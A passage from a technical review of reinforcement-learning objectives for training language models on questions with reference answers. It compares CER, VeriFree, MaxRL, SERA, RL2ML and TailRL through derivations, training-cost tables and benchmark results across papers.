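CER takes less compute when M is smaller. The results in the next table appear to come from the 4B model trained on general data, since the scores match those above. Training ran on four H100 GPUs. The pass counts are the maximum per question, before the program skips repeated answers.

| Reward | Scoring passes | Hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
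| Exact match | 0 | 45.2 | 46.5 |
| Rules | 0 | 54.7 | 47.6 |
| Model-based verifier | – | 57.5 | 47.7 |
| VeriFree | 16 | 58.7 | 44.9 |
| CER, M = 1 | 17 | 47.0 | 46.4 |
| CER, M = 2 | 34 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| CER, M = 4 | 68 | 55.6 | 48.0 |
| CER, M = 8 | 136 | 59.3 | 48.2 |
| CER, M = 16 | 272 | 67.4 | 48.7 |

At M = 16, CER takes 49% longer than exact match. At M = 2, it matches the model-based verifier's score in less time. Raising M from 2 to 16 adds 1.0 points to the score and takes 15 more hours.

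Scoring passes can't explain all of the differences in training time. VeriFree needs about as many passes as CER with M = 1 but took 11.7 hours longer. Rules took 9.5 hours longer than exact match, even though rules need no scoring passes. Policies trained with different rewards write solutions of different lengths, and longer solutions take longer to generate, so the training times probably reflect solution length as well as the time spent computing rewards.

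With M = 1, the weight in the formula cancels. If the single solution is the one that produced the answer, the reward is π(a*|s, q), as in VeriFree. If it is another solution, the reward doesn't depend on the sample's own solution or answer, so the expected update is zero. Xiao and colleagues don't say which solutions they use when M is below N.

They seem to include the answer's own solution, because the run with M = 1 raised the average from 30.8 to 46.4. This evidence isn't conclusive, since some Qwen models improve even with meaningless rewards. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

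If the estimate included the solution being rewarded, then M = 1 is VeriFree's reward without the supervised term on the reference answer. It scored 1.5 points higher than the VeriFree baseline, which would mean that the supervised term lowered the score overall on these data. With one run of each, the difference could be chance.

### Why VeriFree's scores differ between papers

VeriFree slightly beat the model-based verifier in most of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. In the CER paper, after general training, it loses to the verifier on both benchmarks at both model sizes. The two papers used the same base models, the same verifier and questions from the same collection, so their scores can be compared directly:

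| Model and benchmark | Before training, Zhou / Xiao | Verifier, Zhou / Xiao | VeriFree, Zhou / Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 / 42.0 | 63.0 / 63.7 | 63.5 / 58.7 |
| 8B, MMLU-Pro | 59.8 / 51.9 | 65.9 / 67.3 | 67.2 / 65.4 |
| 4B, SuperGPQA | 24.7 / 21.0 | 34.3 / 34.2 | 35.1 / 29.1 |
| 8B, SuperGPQA | 31.0 / 27.0 | 37.1 / 37.7 | 38.0 / 35.5 |

The verifier's scores in the two papers agree to within 1.4 points, while VeriFree's are 1.8 to 6.0 points lower in the CER paper. The difference is therefore mostly in the VeriFree runs. A weak verifier baseline in Zhou and colleagues' experiments can't explain the reversal, even though their verifier runs subtracted 0.5 for bad formatting and up to another 0.5 for answers of the wrong length.

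One possible cause is the training data. Zhou and colleagues excluded long references, which shrink VeriFree's reward. Xiao and colleagues selected questions by subject and level and mention no limit on reference length.

The implementation may also differ. Xiao and colleagues describe VeriFree as a verifier based on the perplexity of the reference answer. They don't say whether their version keeps the reference-answer term, or whether it splits the text just before the last bracket of the answer tag, which Zhou and colleagues needed for stable training.

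Zhou and colleagues also always took the model's most likely token on these benchmarks, whereas Xiao and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6. This may partly explain why the untrained models score 4 to 8 points lower in the CER paper. But it should have affected the verifier-trained models too, and their scores hardly differ between the two papers.

VeriFree also trailed rules and General Reasoner in *RLPR*'s reproduction, which tried two prompts for VeriFree and kept its original one because it worked better. In a separate test on a 3-billion-parameter model, VeriFree was sensitive to the prompt and lost 8.0 points with that same original one, while the score of RLPR's own method changed little between prompts. The best prompt for VeriFree evidently depends on the rest of the set-up.

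Grading makes these scores still harder to compare. *RLPR* sampled answers to 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and used language models as graders, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the default and GPT-4.1 for harder benchmarks such as TheoremQA and Minerva. Both papers also tested several models that other groups had released. On MMLU-Pro, General Reasoner scored 58.7 in the VeriFree paper and 55.4 in *RLPR*, while SimpleRL-Zoo scored 51.2 and 54.1. The gap between the two models is 7.5 points in the VeriFree paper but 1.3 in *RLPR*, although neither model had any further training.

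Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend naming the grader with every result. As an example of scores that depend on the grader, they cite *RLPR* and *DARL*, in which Huang and colleagues criticise overfitting to reference answers. But for VeriFree, the two papers report identical scores on all six benchmarks they share, even though *DARL* names a different grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. *DARL* appears to have copied *RLPR*'s numbers, so its VeriFree results don't count as a replication. Its VeriFree average is lower, 45.5 instead of 49.4, because it leaves out the seventh benchmark.

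The comparison at Meta by Kwiatkowski and colleagues is the closest to an independent replication. With Llama, VeriFree's reward and exact match gave the same accuracy on sampled answers, as the theory predicts, but with Qwen, VeriFree was about two points lower. The reported spread between runs was under 0.4 points, though two runs per method are too few to estimate it well. The experiment supports VeriFree's link with exact match, but it didn't include a model-based verifier, so it can't show whether VeriFree is better than one.

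CER has had less outside testing. All the results above come from Xiao and colleagues' own experiments on one family of models, and Gupta and Joshi don't mention CER in their survey, which covers work up to September 2026. The survey found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and that several central results in the field are each based on a single run.

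## Maximum-likelihood reinforcement learning: conditioning the update on correct answers

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced MaxRL, which averages over the same answer-conditioned distribution as CER but uses the average to set the update instead of the reward, which stays at 0 or 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average probability of success, whereas MaxRL aims to raise the average logarithm of that probability, as supervised training does when it minimises cross-entropy.

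### An average over successes

Write p for the exact-match probability π(a*|q). The gradient of its logarithm is

∇ log p = ∇p / p

= E[ R · ∇ log π(s, a|q) ] / P(R = 1)

= E[ ∇ log π(s, a|q) | R = 1 ]

The second line uses the policy gradient for ∇p and the fact that p is the probability of R = 1. The third line follows from the definition of a conditional expectation, since multiplying by R removes the failures and dividing by p averages over the successes. The gradient of the log success probability is therefore the average of ∇ log π(s, a|q), which statisticians call the score, over the successful samples. Davis and Recht made a similar observation in 2025.

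In the running example, three quarters of the successes are s1 followed by a*, and the rest are s2 followed by a*. The first has the score (0.5, 0.4, 0) and the second has (−0.5, 0, 0.8), so their average score over the successes is (0.25, 0.30, 0.20). This is the exact-match gradient, (0.10, 0.12, 0.08), divided by 0.4.

For a single question, the logarithm changes only the size of the update. In a batch of many questions, it also changes how much each one counts, because it multiplies each question's gradient by 1/p. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 on one question increases the objective as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1 on another. Under exact match, the second improvement increases the objective 50 times as much as the first.

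Training a model on its own correct solutions is an older idea. STaR (2022) samples solutions from the model, fine-tunes it on those that reach the right answer, and repeats. When the model fails, it gets the answer as a hint and tries to write a solution that leads to it. TRICE (2023) made the link to maximum likelihood explicit by treating the solution as a hidden variable and maximising the log of the correct answer's total probability across all solutions. To approximate the distribution of successful solutions, it stores one successful solution per question and replaces it whenever the model samples another that reaches the correct answer.

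### The logarithm as a sum of pass@k terms

The logarithm has a standard series expansion around p = 1:

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Here (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent samples all fail. The probability that at least one succeeds, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Differentiating the series therefore gives

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + (1/2) · ∇pass@2 + (1/3) · ∇pass@3 + …

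Pass@1 equals p, so exact-match training keeps only the first term. Tajwar and colleagues therefore describe ordinary reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood.

How good the approximation is depends on p. The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p, so the factors of k cancel and the sum becomes

∇p · [ 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … ] = ∇p / p

For hard questions, the bracket needs many more terms to come close to its full sum. With p = 0.4, it adds up to 2.5, and the first four terms give 2.18. With p = 0.01, it adds up to 100, but the first four terms give only 3.9.

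### Dividing by K instead of N

Suppose the program samples N solutions and answers, of which K match the reference. REINFORCE adds up the scores of the K matching samples and divides by N. MaxRL divides the same sum by K, or makes no update if K is 0.

| Method | Update | Unbiased for the gradient of |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | (1/N) · Σ R_i u_i | pass@1 |
| MaxRL | (1/K) · Σ R_i u_i | pass@1 + pass@2 / 2 + … + pass@N / N |

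The proof for MaxRL is short. If there is at least one success, the successful samples are independent draws from the distribution of successes, so their average score has the expected value ∇ log p. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The expected update is therefore

[ 1 − (1 − p)^N ] · ∇p / p

and the fraction in front of ∇p is the sum of the first N terms of the geometric series.

More samples make the REINFORCE estimate less noisy but leave its objective unchanged. Under MaxRL, they also bring the objective closer to log p. JEPO's group bound approaches log p too as the group grows, but in small groups its gradient points in a somewhat different direction. MaxRL's expected update for a question always points in the direction of the exact-match gradient and differs from the gradient of log p only in being shorter. With groups of four in the running example, it is 87% as long.

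### The cost of a baseline

To reduce noise, Tajwar and colleagues subtract the average score of all N samples. Each sample's weight is then its reward divided by the group's mean reward, minus 1. For the earlier group with answers a*, b, c and c, the weights are 3, −1, −1 and −1, compared with 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3 under RLOO. This is a one-line change in the code.

Subtracting the average score everywhere would leave the expected update unchanged, because scores average to zero. But the program skips groups without a success, which Tajwar and colleagues found simpler and more effective. In those groups, the average score has the expected value −∇p / (1 − p). They occur with probability (1 − p)^N, so skipping them leaves (1 − p)^(N−1) · ∇p to subtract from the remaining groups. The expected update becomes

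[ 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1) ] · ∇ log p

The baseline thus removes one term from the series. The factor in brackets is almost 1 for an easy question. For a question with p = 0.01 and groups of 16, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.14, so the question gets about a seventh of its intended weight.

The next table gives the weight on ∇p for questions of different difficulty. Tajwar and colleagues give GRPO's weight in the limit of large groups, 1/√(p(1 − p)). The values here are for groups of 16, which makes the comparison with MaxRL fairer.

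| Success probability | Exact match with RLOO | GRPO, groups of 16 | MaxRL, groups of 16 | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.7 | 14.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Maximum likelihood weights the hardest of these questions 50 times as heavily as the one with p = 0.5. The ratio is 7 for MaxRL and 2 for GRPO. GRPO also gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right.

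### The same distribution in CER and MaxRL

The solutions behind successful samples follow the answer-conditioned distribution π(s|q, a*), so we can also write the MaxRL gradient as

Σ_s π(s|q, a*) · [ ∇ log π(s|q) + ∇ log π(a*|s, q) ]

In the running example, these are the weights of 0.75 for s1 and 0.25 for s2. CER uses them to average VeriFree's rewards, while MaxRL uses them to average gradients. MaxRL needs no scoring passes because its successful samples are already distributed according to these weights.

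MaxRL also avoids the problem with CER's detached update. Its 0-or-1 reward doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so the update isn't missing a term. MaxRL makes a* more likely after both solutions, whereas detached CER makes a* less likely after s1.

However, MaxRL gets no signal from a group without a match, while VeriFree and CER usually get some. The two approaches can be combined, because Tajwar and colleagues extend MaxRL to graded, non-negative rewards. They divide each reward by the group mean, so that the update targets the log of the expected reward. With VeriFree's reward, this objective is again log p, provided the update keeps the reference-answer term. In a group with solutions s1, s1, s2 and s2, the rewards 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give s1 a total weight of 0.75 and s2 a weight of 0.25, even if none of the sampled answers is a*. JEPO weights its reference-answer term in the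 same way. Tajwar and colleagues tested their extension only on mazes, with higher rewards for shorter paths, where it beat GRPO.

Conditioning the update on success makes the strictness of the check matter more. Tajwar and colleagues define success by meaning and rely on the check to recognise paraphrases. If the check is exact match, p may be low only because the reference is worded unusually. For the question about quantum physics, where p may be about 0.125, MaxRL with groups of 16 pushes the policy towards the bare "No" about seven times as hard as plain exact match does.

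### Experiments with MaxRL

Tajwar and colleagues first trained a network from scratch to classify ImageNet pictures, a task where they could compute maximum likelihood exactly. The network samples a label and gets a reward of 1 if it is right, so maximum likelihood is ordinary cross-entropy training. An untrained network is right about once in a thousand tries, and REINFORCE barely improved on that, even with many samples per picture. GRPO made progress but stayed behind cross-entropy, while MaxRL nearly matched cross-entropy with 1,024 or more samples.

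The second task was finding a path through a 17-by-17 maze. A transformer with 3 million parameters trained on a million different mazes, with 4 to 128 samples per maze. MaxRL with 4 samples beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. In a longer run with smaller batches, MaxRL solved 84.4% of test mazes on the first try, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

For the third, they trained a language model with 360 million parameters on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the data, with 128 samples per problem. PKPO, one of the baselines, directly optimises pass@k, with k set to 16 here.

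| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL | 33.2 | 60.3 | 75.0 | 83.4 |
| PKPO | 30.7 | 53.6 | 67.2 | 75.9 |
| GRPO | 29.3 | 40.1 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| RLOO | 27.5 | 38.8 | 44.6 | 48.5 |

MaxRL's lead is small at pass@1 and very large at pass@1024. RLOO and GRPO drove most training problems to a success rate of either 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept a broad spread of success rates. MaxRL also does better at pass@1, which RLOO optimises directly, and at pass@16, which PKPO optimises directly. This is surprising, and a better objective can't explain it by itself. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that combining the pass@k terms makes better use of the training signal, but they leave the question open.

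The largest experiment trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 samples per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, it had a higher pass@k than both GRPO and the base model.

The claimed gain of up to 20 times in test-time efficiency comes from this experiment. It is a reduction in the number of samples a trained model needs to reach a given pass@k, when a perfect verifier picks out the correct one. GRPO-trained models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples on the four main benchmarks, and up to 20.5 times as many on four others. The gain matters for tasks such as formal proof, where a program can check each attempt. A user who asks for one answer gets only the much smaller gain at pass@1.

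Without a verifier, one can take the most common answer among thousands of samples as the model's final answer. By this measure, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with MaxRL beat the one trained with GRPO by 7 points on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, and by 1.5 to 3.4 points on the other four benchmarks. On each of the two AIME sets, the lead was one question out of 30.

Tajwar and colleagues also tested whether MaxRL teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before. With 4,096 samples per question on AIME 2025, the untrained model and the GRPO model each solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once, and the MaxRL model solved 27. The MaxRL model solved three questions that neither of the other models solved, but only 15 of its 12,288 samples on those three were correct, so a rerun could easily change the number of questions solved.

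### SERA: more samples for harder questions

The attenuation factor differs between questions in the same batch, which can change the direction of the combined update. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, keep the total number of samples fixed and redistribute them to make the factors as equal as possible. The rule for question q is

N_q = 1 + c / ( −log(1 − p_q) )

where p_q is its success probability and c is a constant that makes the numbers add up to the budget. Suppose two questions have success probabilities of 0.05 and 0.2 and share 32 samples. With 16 each, their factors are 0.54 and 0.96. With 25 and 7, the factors are 0.71 and 0.74. The harder question gains at the expense of the easier one, whose update shrinks.

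Dividing each update by its factor would also restore the balance on average. But it would not help groups without a success, and dividing by a factor of 0.14 would multiply the update's variance by about 50.

The success probabilities are unknown in practice, so the program estimates them from earlier passes through the data. It also gives each sample less weight when its question has more samples, so that the question doesn't count for more than others. Questions that are unlikely to produce both successes and failures may get no samples.

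On ImageNet, where exact probabilities are available, the reallocation raised the average cosine similarity between the sampled gradient and the exact maximum-likelihood gradient from 0.43 to 0.63. Chen and colleagues then trained the same 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K, with an average of 16 samples per problem instead of 128.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.8 | 76.3 | 84.4 |
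| GRPO | 30.5 | 49.3 | 50.6 |
| PKPO | 19.9 | 84.9 | 90.2 |
| MaxRL | 32.6 | 68.4 | 72.2 |
| SERA | 33.0 | 73.2 | 77.3 |

SERA improves on MaxRL by about 5 points at pass@128 and pass@256, with little change at pass@1. The table also qualifies the original results, because with groups of 16 samples MaxRL ends well below the untrained model at pass@256. PKPO beats MaxRL by 18 points there but does much worse at pass@1. This fits the theory, in which a smaller group moves MaxRL's objective back towards ordinary exact match. Much of MaxRL's advantage in preserving pass@k therefore depends on using large groups.

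### RL2ML: is 1/p the right weight?

SERA takes maximum likelihood as the target. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, questions whether getting closer to it is always better, and defines a family of objectives that weight each question by 1/p^γ. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning, γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood, and values above 1 favour hard questions even more. For any γ, Zheng derives an update that depends only on the number of successes in the group and is unbiased for a truncated version of the objective.

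γ determines how strongly the policy reacts to a rare success. If one sample in a group of 16 succeeds, ordinary reinforcement learning multiplies its score by 1/16. The multiplier is 0.28 for γ = 0.5, 1 for MaxRL and 8.5 for γ = 2. A large multiplier on a single sample makes the update noisy, and the noise grows with γ, fastest on the hardest questions, according to Zheng's variance formula.

Zheng also points out that a larger weight makes the whole update larger. If two methods use the same learning rate, the one with larger weights may do better simply because it takes bigger steps. This is a fair concern about MaxRL's maze experiments, which used one learning rate throughout. Optimisers that rescale gradients would reduce the effect, though. On ImageNet, Tajwar and colleagues tried several learning rates and found the same one generally worked well for all methods.

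Once the steps have equal length, the best γ depends on the metric, the noise and how easily each question's success probability can change. A model that can make little progress on its hardest questions in the time available may do better with γ below 1. Zheng illustrates this with stylised curves, so this argument against treating maximum likelihood as the ideal remains theoretical.

### Tail-Likelihood RL: graded rewards

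Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend MaxRL to graded rewards in a different way from dividing by the group mean. Any threshold τ turns a graded reward r into a 0-or-1 reward for exceeding τ. Their method, TailRL, averages the log-probability of success over all thresholds between 0 and 1:

∫ log P(r > τ) dτ

If the reward is always 0 or 1, every threshold gives the same log p, and TailRL reduces to MaxRL. For graded rewards, the best reward among k samples replaces pass@k in the series.

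To compute the update, the program splits the credit for each threshold equally among the samples whose rewards exceed it. With rewards of 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, all four samples share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2 and get 0.05 each. The two better samples share the credit for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6 and get another 0.2 each. Each better sample therefore gets 0.25, five times as much credit as each of the others, although its reward is only three times as high.

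The clearest result comes from training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make C++ programs run faster. The reward is 0 for an incorrect program and otherwise equals the speed-up, so copying the original safely earns 1. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO converged on copying. TailRL led to more incorrect programs but raised the average reward to 2.92, and the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average.

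TailRL's objective is less closely related to exact match than the log of the expected reward is. The expected reward equals ∫ P(r > τ) dτ, so by Jensen's inequality the TailRL objective is at most the log of the expected reward. With VeriFree's reward, the objective would therefore be a lower bound on log π(a*|q). However, Ramasubramanian and colleagues assume a fixed reward function, and a reward computed from the policy's own probabilities would again add a term to the gradient.
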